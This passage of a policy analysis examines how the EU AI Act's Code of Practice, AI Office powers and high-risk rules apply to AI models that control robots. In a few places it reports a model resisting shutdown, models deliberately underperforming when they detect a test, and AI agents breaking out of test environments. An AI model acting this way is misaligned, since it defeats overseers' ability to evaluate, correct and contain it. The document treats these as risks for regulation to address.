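Robot control can affect the risks on this list, although the list does not include injuries caused by robots. A model that can operate laboratory robots might carry out steps its user could not perform in making a pathogen. A model that resists being shut down is also more dangerous if it is controlling a machine such as a forklift.

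To identify other systemic risks, the signatory first compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. The signatory must consider information about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

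The company then examines the nature and sources of each risk. A risk is systemic only if it meets the definition in Article 3(65). The company also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, set off chain reactions or be hard to reverse.

The Code lists 14 model capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to control physical systems" and the ability to process multiple modalities (for example, "text, images, audio, video, and further modalities"). Robot movements and 3D scenes could be further modalities, though the Code does not name them. It also lists tools that let a model interact with hardware, access to physical systems "including critical infrastructure", and a lack of reliable performance. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act includes "novel or combined modalities" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

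A signatory must therefore consider robot control when it looks for further systemic risks. But the Code treats robot control as a possible source of risk, not a risk in itself, so the signatory may conclude that robot control creates no systemic risk in this case.

### Risk modelling

For each systemic risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios and works out how the harm could come about. In the earlier example, a planner misinterprets a flood warning and sends thousands of robots to block the same bridges. For this to happen, the planner has to accept a misleading input and produce a harmful plan, the robot makers' software has to let the commands through, and the operators have to react too slowly. The provider can look for evidence on each step.

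It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. If it puts the chance of the bridge scenario at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year and the damage at €1 billion to €5 billion, the expected loss is between €1 million and €50 million a year. The Code allows a range like this, but also a single word such as "moderate", which gives the AI Office much less to check.

### Model evaluations

The provider must run at least state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". The Code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond providers' existing best practice.

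The Code's examples of evaluation methods include sets of questions and answers, simulations, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. They also include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait in order to study it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed list of questions is unlikely to reveal unexpected behaviour.

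Appendix 3 sets three standards for these evaluations:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself, for example because the sample is large enough and the test questions were not in the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
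- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Testers also have to bring out the model's full abilities. A model might score badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and they must give it at least the software and tools it will have in expected use. If the provider plans to connect the model to robots, testing it only in a chat window would probably not be enough for any risk that those robots affect.

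Evaluation teams need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests that a relevant doctorate, development of a recognised evaluation method or three years of work in the field can serve as evidence. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

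Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that the company has already assessed, or that was on the market before the Code. A company that adds robot control to an otherwise unchanged model might not qualify for this exception, because it has to consider whether the new abilities materially increase the risk.

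The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could often have trouble finding qualified evaluators for robots. Christoph describes the pool of them as thin even for general-purpose models, and few are likely to have experience with robots as well.

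### The decision to release a model

Before testing, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For risks outside the four mandatory ones, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A tier for robot control might begin when a model can direct an unfamiliar machine through a ten-step task without help.

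The provider compares the results with its criteria and allows a safety margin for test errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. It may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment, if necessary keeping the model off the market or restricting access to it. Possible safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and releasing it to vetted users first.

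Cybersecurity measures must protect the model against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's measures include an internal register of every device that stores unreleased model parameters. If a model with unreleased parameters ran on 50,000 delivery robots, the register would apparently need 50,000 entries. A provider may use a different measure if it achieves the same aim.

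### The Model Report

The provider submits its assessment to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model and its expected uses, explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and lists the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail if they lack the capacity, which could help a robotics start-up.

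The provider must update the report if the reasoning in it no longer holds, for example after the model gains access to new tools or customers start using it in a materially different way. A general language model that robot makers widely adopt after release could therefore need a new assessment, even if the model has not changed. The provider must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

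The AI Office receives the full report. Signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Robot makers and researchers may therefore have to rely on system cards, the reports that developers publish voluntarily about their models, to find out whether anyone has tested a model's ability to control machines.

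### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the provider monitors the model through methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who find faults, and studying usage records. If it also sells or operates AI systems that contain the model, it must monitor the model inside them. A company that puts its own model in its own robots would have to collect information from those robots, while one that only sells the model could rely more on its customers for this information.

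The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

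| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

While the incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

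### When a robot injury is a serious incident for the model provider

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms in the table, except cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A model is not an AI system, so the incident in this definition is the robot's. Under the Code, the model's provider must report the incident if the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did.

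A serious incident does not have to involve a systemic risk. An ordinary fault in a fleet of robots is unlikely to meet the definition of systemic risk, but a single serious injury can be a serious incident. The duty to report may therefore cover more cases of physical harm than the duty to evaluate.

The closest official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers reports by providers of high-risk systems. It expressly excludes reports under Article 55, so it can serve only as a comparison. The draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Serious harm to health includes an injury that requires in-patient hospital treatment or temporarily impairs a part of the body, so a broken wrist would probably qualify.

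Suppose a planner misinterprets a spoken instruction and drives a delivery robot into a passer-by, who breaks a wrist. By the draft's test, the planner's error caused the injury, and its provider would have 15 days to report it. The provider would not have to report the injury if the planner gave a sensible command and a worn brake failed. The robot would not have moved without the command, but the brake failure caused the injury. If the AI Office treated every command as a cause, it would receive a report on almost every serious injury by a robot with a planner.

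The draft also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not harm caused by users' wrong and unexpected actions. For example, a provider should foresee that a shop assistant might give its robot an ambiguous order, but could much less easily foresee someone removing the robot's sensors and riding on it.

The cause will often be unclear at first, for example if the robot also contains another company's policy model. A provider that reasonably suspects its own model must still report and can complete the analysis later. But the provider may hear of the accident well after the robot maker does. The Code therefore requires it to check sources such as police and media reports, and to tell the companies that use its model how to report incidents.

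The robot maker may have a separate duty under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. For medical devices, as the European Commission notes in its draft, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Article 55 has no such limit, so if a systemic-risk model in a surgical robot caused an injury, the model's provider could have to report it to the AI Office even if the robot's maker had nothing to report under Article 73.

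The criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified, as Christoph also points out.

### A frontier model offered with robot control

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to makers of warehouse robots. Each maker supplies a list of commands, such as "lift crate" or "drive to bay 4", and the model selects which ones to use. The company has signed the Code and wants to release the model in the EU.

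The provider must assess the four mandatory risks, taking the robot commands into account where they are relevant. It must also consider whether robot control creates a further systemic risk. It might decide that dropped crates and collisions are ordinary product defects, in which case the Code does not require it to test for them. Or it might conclude that its model could make thousands of machines at ports and power stations fail together, and it would then have to evaluate that risk with state-of-the-art methods.

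Even then, no step in the Code expressly requires a test with a real robot. The table shows how each step applies to this model.

| Step | What the company must do about robot control | Test with a real robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Set points for lighter tests, which may include the first connection to a robot | Not mentioned |
| Risk identification | Consider control of physical systems as a possible source of risk | Not mentioned |
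| Risk modelling | Describe how a systemic risk could lead to harm | Not mentioned |
| Internal and external evaluation | Test any systemic risk in the relevant modalities, with tools that match expected use | Left to the company's judgement |
| Release decision | Allow for the limits of the tests in the safety margin | Not mentioned |
| Model Report | Explain how it tested the model and what it found | Not mentioned |
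| Monitoring | Gather information on use, including from any robots it sells or operates itself | Left to the company's judgement |
| Incident reports | Report serious injuries that its model caused | Not mentioned, but the reports concern real accidents |

The company could use a simulator instead of physical tests if it shows that the differences between the simulated and real robots do not undermine the result. The Code lists simulations as a valid method, and a simulated robot can accept the same commands as a real one. The strongest argument for physical tests is that the evaluation rules require the tools in the test to match those in expected use, and the result to be a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A simulator would be easier to justify for testing whether the model sends robots through a fire door than for testing whether a wet crate slips from a gripper.

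Physical tests also take a long time if the fault is rare. Suppose the company wants to show that a dangerous fault occurs less than once in 10,000 hours of operation. If faults occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours at exactly that rate is:

e^(−T / 10,000)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when T is about 30,000 hours, so the company would need about that many hours without a fault to be 95 per cent confident. A robot that works eight hours a day completes 160 hours in the 20 business days considered suitable for most evaluations under the Code, so the company would need 188 robots to finish in that time. It would need more in practice, because the 20 days also include designing the test and analysing the results. A simulator could run thousands of copies at once, but it would reveal the fault only if it reproduced the conditions that cause it.

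If the company's model could output only movements, it would probably not be general-purpose, and none of these steps would apply.

### How much the Code leaves to providers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers' wide discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could together weaken the constraints on AI agents. This could happen with robots. In the warehouse example, two companies with identical models could both follow the Code in good faith even if one tested a fleet of robots for months and the other ran no robot tests.

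The usual reply is that fixed tests age quickly. The Code states that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and it relies on broad objectives so that its rules stay relevant as AI develops. A test written for robot arms that sort parts would reveal little about a humanoid that carries boxes through a crowd, and developers could train their models to pass a fixed test. The Code instead requires providers to keep up with the state of the art and to update their Model Reports if evaluation methods improve enough to undermine an earlier assessment.

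This is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into the Code, but a weaker reason to let companies decide whether to test robot control at all. A general requirement to test a model with the kinds of machines it will control, real or simulated, would not become outdated each time a new robot appeared.

Christoph proposes a compromise that would standardise the reports but let providers choose the tests. Each evaluation summary would identify the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to bring out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. Regulators could then compare results from different methods. For robots, it would make sense to add the type of machine or simulator.

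A common format would not help if a company ruled out robot control at the start and so had no results to report. But the Model Report must also describe how the company identified its risks, so the AI Office can see the reasoning and question it. To do that well, the office needs people who understand both frontier models and robots. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter were already concerned about staffing in 2025 and supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

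## How the AI Office can issue and enforce evaluation guidance

The Code of Practice leaves providers to decide whether to test a model's control of robots. The European Commission could set clearer expectations through several instruments, some advisory and others legally binding. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would prepare most of them. It can also examine a model without publishing guidance first.

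### The available instruments

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Legal effect | Could it contain tests for robot or world models? | Adopted so far for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission | Not binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Yes, as recommendations | Scope guidelines, 2025 |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | Voluntary | Yes, for companies that sign | Code of Practice, 2025 |
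| Delegated act (Article 51(3)) | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Binding | Only benchmarks for classifying models | None known |
| Implementing act (Articles 92(6) and 101(6)) | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | No, it covers procedure | Regulation 2026/1755, July 2026 |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | Yes, in detail | None known |
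| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission, by implementing act | Providers follow them or justify an equivalent solution | Yes, in detail | None known |

Guidelines are probably the quickest option. The Commission opened its consultation on the scope guidelines on 22 April 2025 and had a final text by 18 July. The topics listed in Article 96 concern AI systems, but the article also gives the Commission a general task of explaining how to apply the Act, which it used to cover general-purpose models. It could do the same for evaluating robot planners. Guidelines could recommend a type of simulator or a number of trials, though a provider could still choose another adequate method. The Commission also plans to review the scope guidelines as technology and the market develop, and it could then add a robot policy model to the examples.

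A code of practice has more effect in practice. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce their fines. A company that doesn't sign must explain how else it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk may sign the safety commitments too, which might suit a robotics company that wants to reassure its customers.

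Until July 2026, the Commission could also give a code general validity in the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The 2026 amendment removed this option. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives), and publishes the result. Any robot tests that the Code's drafters added would therefore remain voluntary.

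A delegated act under Article 51(3) could change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or add benchmarks for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. One benchmark might count how many unfamiliar machines a planner can control. It would help classify the model but would not oblige the provider to run a safety test. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three months.

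Harmonised standards are the best place for detailed test methods. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist, and a provider that follows a standard has a stronger legal position than one that follows the Code. But Christoph reported in February 2026 that the standards bodies were working mainly on high-risk systems. If standards for general-purpose models are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can write common specifications instead. In the meantime, the AI Office may take other relevant technical standards into account when it assesses compliance. A provider could therefore benefit from following a good industry standard for robot testing, even without a presumption of compliance.

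According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the implementing act on enforcement procedures as the top priority. The other priorities were regulatory sandboxes, the AI Office's role and a review of the compute threshold. MLex, which saw the note, does not mention the threshold review in its short public summary.

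The Commission gave lower priority to systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, though it was unclear whether this ruled out new rules on them in 2026. Of these, the systemic-risk criteria in Annex XIII matter most for robots. The Commission could add robot movements to the annex's examples of inputs and outputs, which already include biological sequences.

### Requests for information and model evaluations

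Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require measures and prepare fines.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

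In the earlier example of a systemic-risk language model for warehouse robots, the provider might conclude that robot control creates no systemic risk and run no robot tests. The AI Office could then ask for the reasoning behind that conclusion and for any accident data that robot makers had sent to the provider.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

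The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include an online interface, the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluation where necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

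The Commission can set minimum requirements for response time and throughput, which is especially useful for testing robots because a slow connection might make a planner fail a task it could otherwise complete. If evaluators had the weights, they could run the model on their own computers and connect it to a simulator. However, the regulation concerns access to the model and does not mention machines. The provider of a planner may not own any robots, so the AI Office would probably have to obtain its own or work with a laboratory that has them.

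The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the draft in April 2026. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) welcomed the broad access because outside testers usually see only a model's inputs and outputs. It gave the example of METR, an evaluation organisation, whose early test of OpenAI's o3 model could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

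The final text includes declarations of interest and a rule that lets the Commission dismiss experts who lose their independence, both of which the institute had requested. The institute also wanted evaluations to last long enough for a model's complexity and risk, and wanted the Commission to publish summaries of the results, but the chapter on evaluations requires neither. The length of an evaluation matters particularly for robots, because rare physical faults may take tens of thousands of operating hours to appear. Robot makers would also benefit from published results, since they cannot otherwise learn what the AI Office found about a planner they use.

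### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. It can also require safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A fault that made warehouse robots drop crates would probably not justify such safeguards, because it would not normally be a systemic risk.

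The implementing regulation adds interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, for urgent cases. The Commission can order them only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Failure to report a serious incident could be such evidence, but an injury caused by a robot is not in itself evidence against the model's provider. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. The Future of Life Institute had objected to this limit in the draft because investigations of complex models can take a long time.

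Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. A robotics start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's revenue, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must present its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond.

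A robot maker that builds someone else's general-purpose model into its product can complain to the AI Office, for instance if the provider withholds technical information it owes. Mondaq expects this channel to become more important. The Future of Life Institute warned that complainants often depend on the provider and might fear losing access to the model. It criticised the draft for not expressly keeping their identity confidential.

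### Supervision of systems built on a provider's own model

Besides the powers over models described above, the AI Office supervises some AI systems. The original Article 75(1) let it monitor a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising such systems, but leaves those related to Annex I products, including most robots, with national authorities.

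According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Future of Life Institute found that neither the draft implementing act nor Article 101 specified when periodic penalties would apply to model providers or how high they could be.

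If a company trains a general-purpose world model and offers it to the public as an interactive simulator, the AI Office normally supervises both the model and the simulator. It is less clear who supervises a planning service that runs in the cloud and directs other companies' robots. The service is not a machine, but it could count as a system "related to" one. In that case, a national authority would be responsible for the service, and the AI Office would remain responsible for the model.

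The same division affects testing before sale. The AI Office may now set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies develop and test a system under a plan agreed with the regulator. This sandbox can admit only systems that the Office supervises, so most robot makers will need a national sandbox. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up the national sandboxes.

### The first formal requests

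In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not made a comparable offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. That is consistent with Mätzler's date of 24 August, but it means Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right for all of the requests.

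One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke out of their test environments. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents known by late July before making them public. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building secure test environments so it could examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission gave no details, so it is unknown whether these will include simulated robots.

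ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had answered the safety requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

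The Commission has had difficulty counting software incidents, and robot accidents may be harder to count because a provider may have even less information about robots that other companies build and operate. Virkkunen mentioned formal investigations as a possible later step, but as of 9 November the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine in these cases.

Her comments in Lisbon concerned existing duties, such as the use of outside experts to test very capable models, and do not establish that new evaluation guidance is coming. A remark from October 2026 about guiding companies in evaluating their models is also attributed to her, but its source is unclear.

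The AI Office seems to prefer informal contact. CADE reports that the Office, in its 2026 questions and answers, describes technical talks with companies as its main tool and expects to use formal powers when those talks are not enough. A robotics company may therefore first learn in a private conversation what the Office expects of its tests, and that would not help the company's competitors or customers.

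### Scientific advice on evaluation

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. It can also issue alerts about risks and ask the Commission to request information from a provider. In July 2025, the Commission was counting on these alerts to help it monitor models until its full powers began in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before those powers began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

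The European Commission's list of the panel's areas of expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber risks and the measurement of training compute but not robotics, although one of the 60 members, Raja Chatila, is a well-known roboticist. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself.

Another member, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His tasks in that role include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

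The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has a separate pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models are general-purpose and which carry systemic risk. They could help decide whether a broad policy model qualifies, for example, but their task does not include designing safety tests for it.

The Commission has also raised the possibility of a common approach for external evaluators, whose methods it expected to be inconsistent at first. In the scope guidelines, it commits to working on one only "if necessary", and it does not appear to have published one. A common approach could be especially useful for robots, since two laboratories with different arms, objects and lighting may get different results from the same model.

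### Work specific to robots and world models

The scope guidelines, the Code and the implementing regulation contain no test designed for robot models or world models. It is unclear whether the AI Office has published, commissioned or tendered anything specific to embodied AI or world models, because these main documents might not mention a small study or one part of a larger contract.

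## When a robot or simulator is a high-risk AI system

The AI Act has no high-risk category for robots or world models, because Article 6 classifies systems only by product or intended use. The same object-tracking network can therefore be part of a high-risk system in an operating theatre and part of a system that isn't high-risk in a video game.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, is the most detailed guidance on Article 6. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, and no final version appears to be public yet. Mondaq (2026) expects one before the first high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. The guidelines will not be binding. Parts of the draft are out of date because it predates the July amendment. The draft's chapter on regulated products mentions robots only twice and does not mention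 humanoids or world models.

### Robots as regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is an Annex I product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In that assessment, an independent body checks the product's design, its production or both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarified the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that qualifies by its purpose, because it stops or slows an industrial robot when a person enters the robot's cell. A lane assistant qualifies even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because a failure could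 steer the car into a collision. Farm-robot software that only forecasts yields is not a safety component unless an error could endanger someone.

For most robots, the harm a failure could cause matters more than the purpose. A robot policy model may be meant to pick tomatoes, but a wrong movement by a heavy arm could break a grower's wrist, however the provider describes the purpose. The Commission requires a real danger in the product concerned, not just a theoretical one, so the software of a soft, fist-sized toy arm might not qualify.

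The amendment also added Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b). Under Article 6(1a), systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation and similar functions are not safety components. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which do count as safety components. Unlike the definition, Article 6(1b) does not mention property. A tidying robot that could break a vase but not hurt anyone may therefore fall outside the category, although the Commission's earlier draft includes damage to property.

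The condition about third-party assessment is complicated by EU laws that let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow harmonised standards. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), some companies had hoped that this option would take their products out of the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft, however, choosing self-assessment does not change a product's classification.

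The amendment keeps the self-assessment option for products in Annex I's Section A, but only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then, and it covers quality management, which is a separate duty. Unless the missing standards or specifications appear by August 2028, manufacturers of these products will need an independent assessor.

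A Wi-Fi connection does not make a robot high-risk. Annex I includes radio equipment law, but under the new Article 6(1c), an independent assessment does not count toward high-risk classification if the law requires it solely because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety.

### What Sections A and B change

Section A of Annex I lists the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and several other products. Section B lists those on vehicles, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 6(1) applies to both sections, so software that drives a car or guides a scalpel can be high-risk, but the consequences of being high-risk differ between the two sections.

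The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products, but they may become lighter for some of them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where a product's own law already gives equal or better protection, and which of the Act's requirements can be limited as a result.

For high-risk systems in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) leaves only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 in force. The Commission's draft still has the old, shorter list. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes also apply, but only once sector law has incorporated the Act's requirements. None of the remaining articles requires a carmaker to manage risks or document its training data. Articles 102 to 109 instead amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. Article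 60a allows member states to permit real-world tests if they first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission.

For cars and drones, the duty is only to take the requirements into account, not to adopt them, and it has no deadline. The rules for machinery are stricter because the Commission must write corresponding requirements that apply by August 2028. For a car, the high-risk label may have little practical effect until vehicle law changes.

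Read literally, Article 2(2) also has an odd side effect, because it limits the Act only for high-risk systems. If a car has a separate voice assistant whose failure endangers nobody, Article 50 still requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. But if the carmaker merged the assistant with the driving software into one high-risk system, Article 50 would no longer apply to the assistant.

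### Sensitive uses under Annex III

Under Article 6(2), an AI system's use alone can make it high-risk, whatever product it belongs to. Annex III lists the specific uses that count. The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive, although it can amend it by delegated act. Working in a sensitive area does not by itself make a system high-risk. For example, software that helps a judge to interpret the law is high-risk, but a robot that cleans the courtroom is not.

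One of the areas is critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas or electricity. Annex III uses the term "safety component" here too, but according to Mondaq, the Commission interprets it more narrowly than for products. The system must have a protective function, and its user must be an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. A robot that looks for gas leaks for such an operator could qualify, but one that carries tools around the same site apparently would not, even if it could crash into a valve.

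Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use

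The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Adding a human supervisor does not in itself change the classification, since high-risk systems need human oversight anyway.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. In the Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to agentic systems, whose parts act in linked steps, if those steps together serve a high-risk purpose. The draft's chapter on products has no equivalent rule, but the failure test often leads to the same result. For example, if a planner and a policy model together control a robot, an error in either can injure someone.

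### The tests applied to robots and simulators

| AI system | Relevant rule | High-risk? | Do the Act's requirements apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software of a surgical robot | Medical device law, Section A | Yes | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Movement software of a toy robot | Toy law, Section A | Yes, if its failure could hurt a child and the assessment condition is met | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
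| Driving software of a self-driving car | Vehicle law, Section B | Yes | No, only through vehicle law |
| Navigation software of a delivery drone | Aviation law, Section B | Depends on whether the drone needs an independent assessment | No, only through aviation law |
| Robot software that rates workers | Annex III, employment | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027, if it is a separate system |
| World model used only to train or test another system | None | No | No, but the other system's provider may have duties that affect it |

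The surgical robot is the easiest case. The European Commission's *AI Act* page names AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component, and EU medical device law requires an independent assessment for all but the lowest-risk devices. The body that does this assessment can also check the robot against the AI Act. Bodies that already assess medical devices may do both checks for now under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

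A toy robot may contain some software that is a safety component and some that is not. The European Commission says that a system that recommends music in a toy is not a safety component. A system that steers a heavy toy away from the stairs probably is. A talking toy is harder to classify because its chatbot could cause psychological trauma, which the Commission counts as harm, or encourage a child to do something dangerous. If either is a real possibility, the chatbot may be a safety component even though it doesn't control the toy's movement.

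Toy law lets some manufacturers avoid an independent assessment by following harmonised standards. Recital 15 of the new Toy Safety Regulation expressly says this choice should not affect whether the toy's AI is high-risk. For toys, the Commission's reading of the assessment condition therefore has direct support from EU lawmakers.

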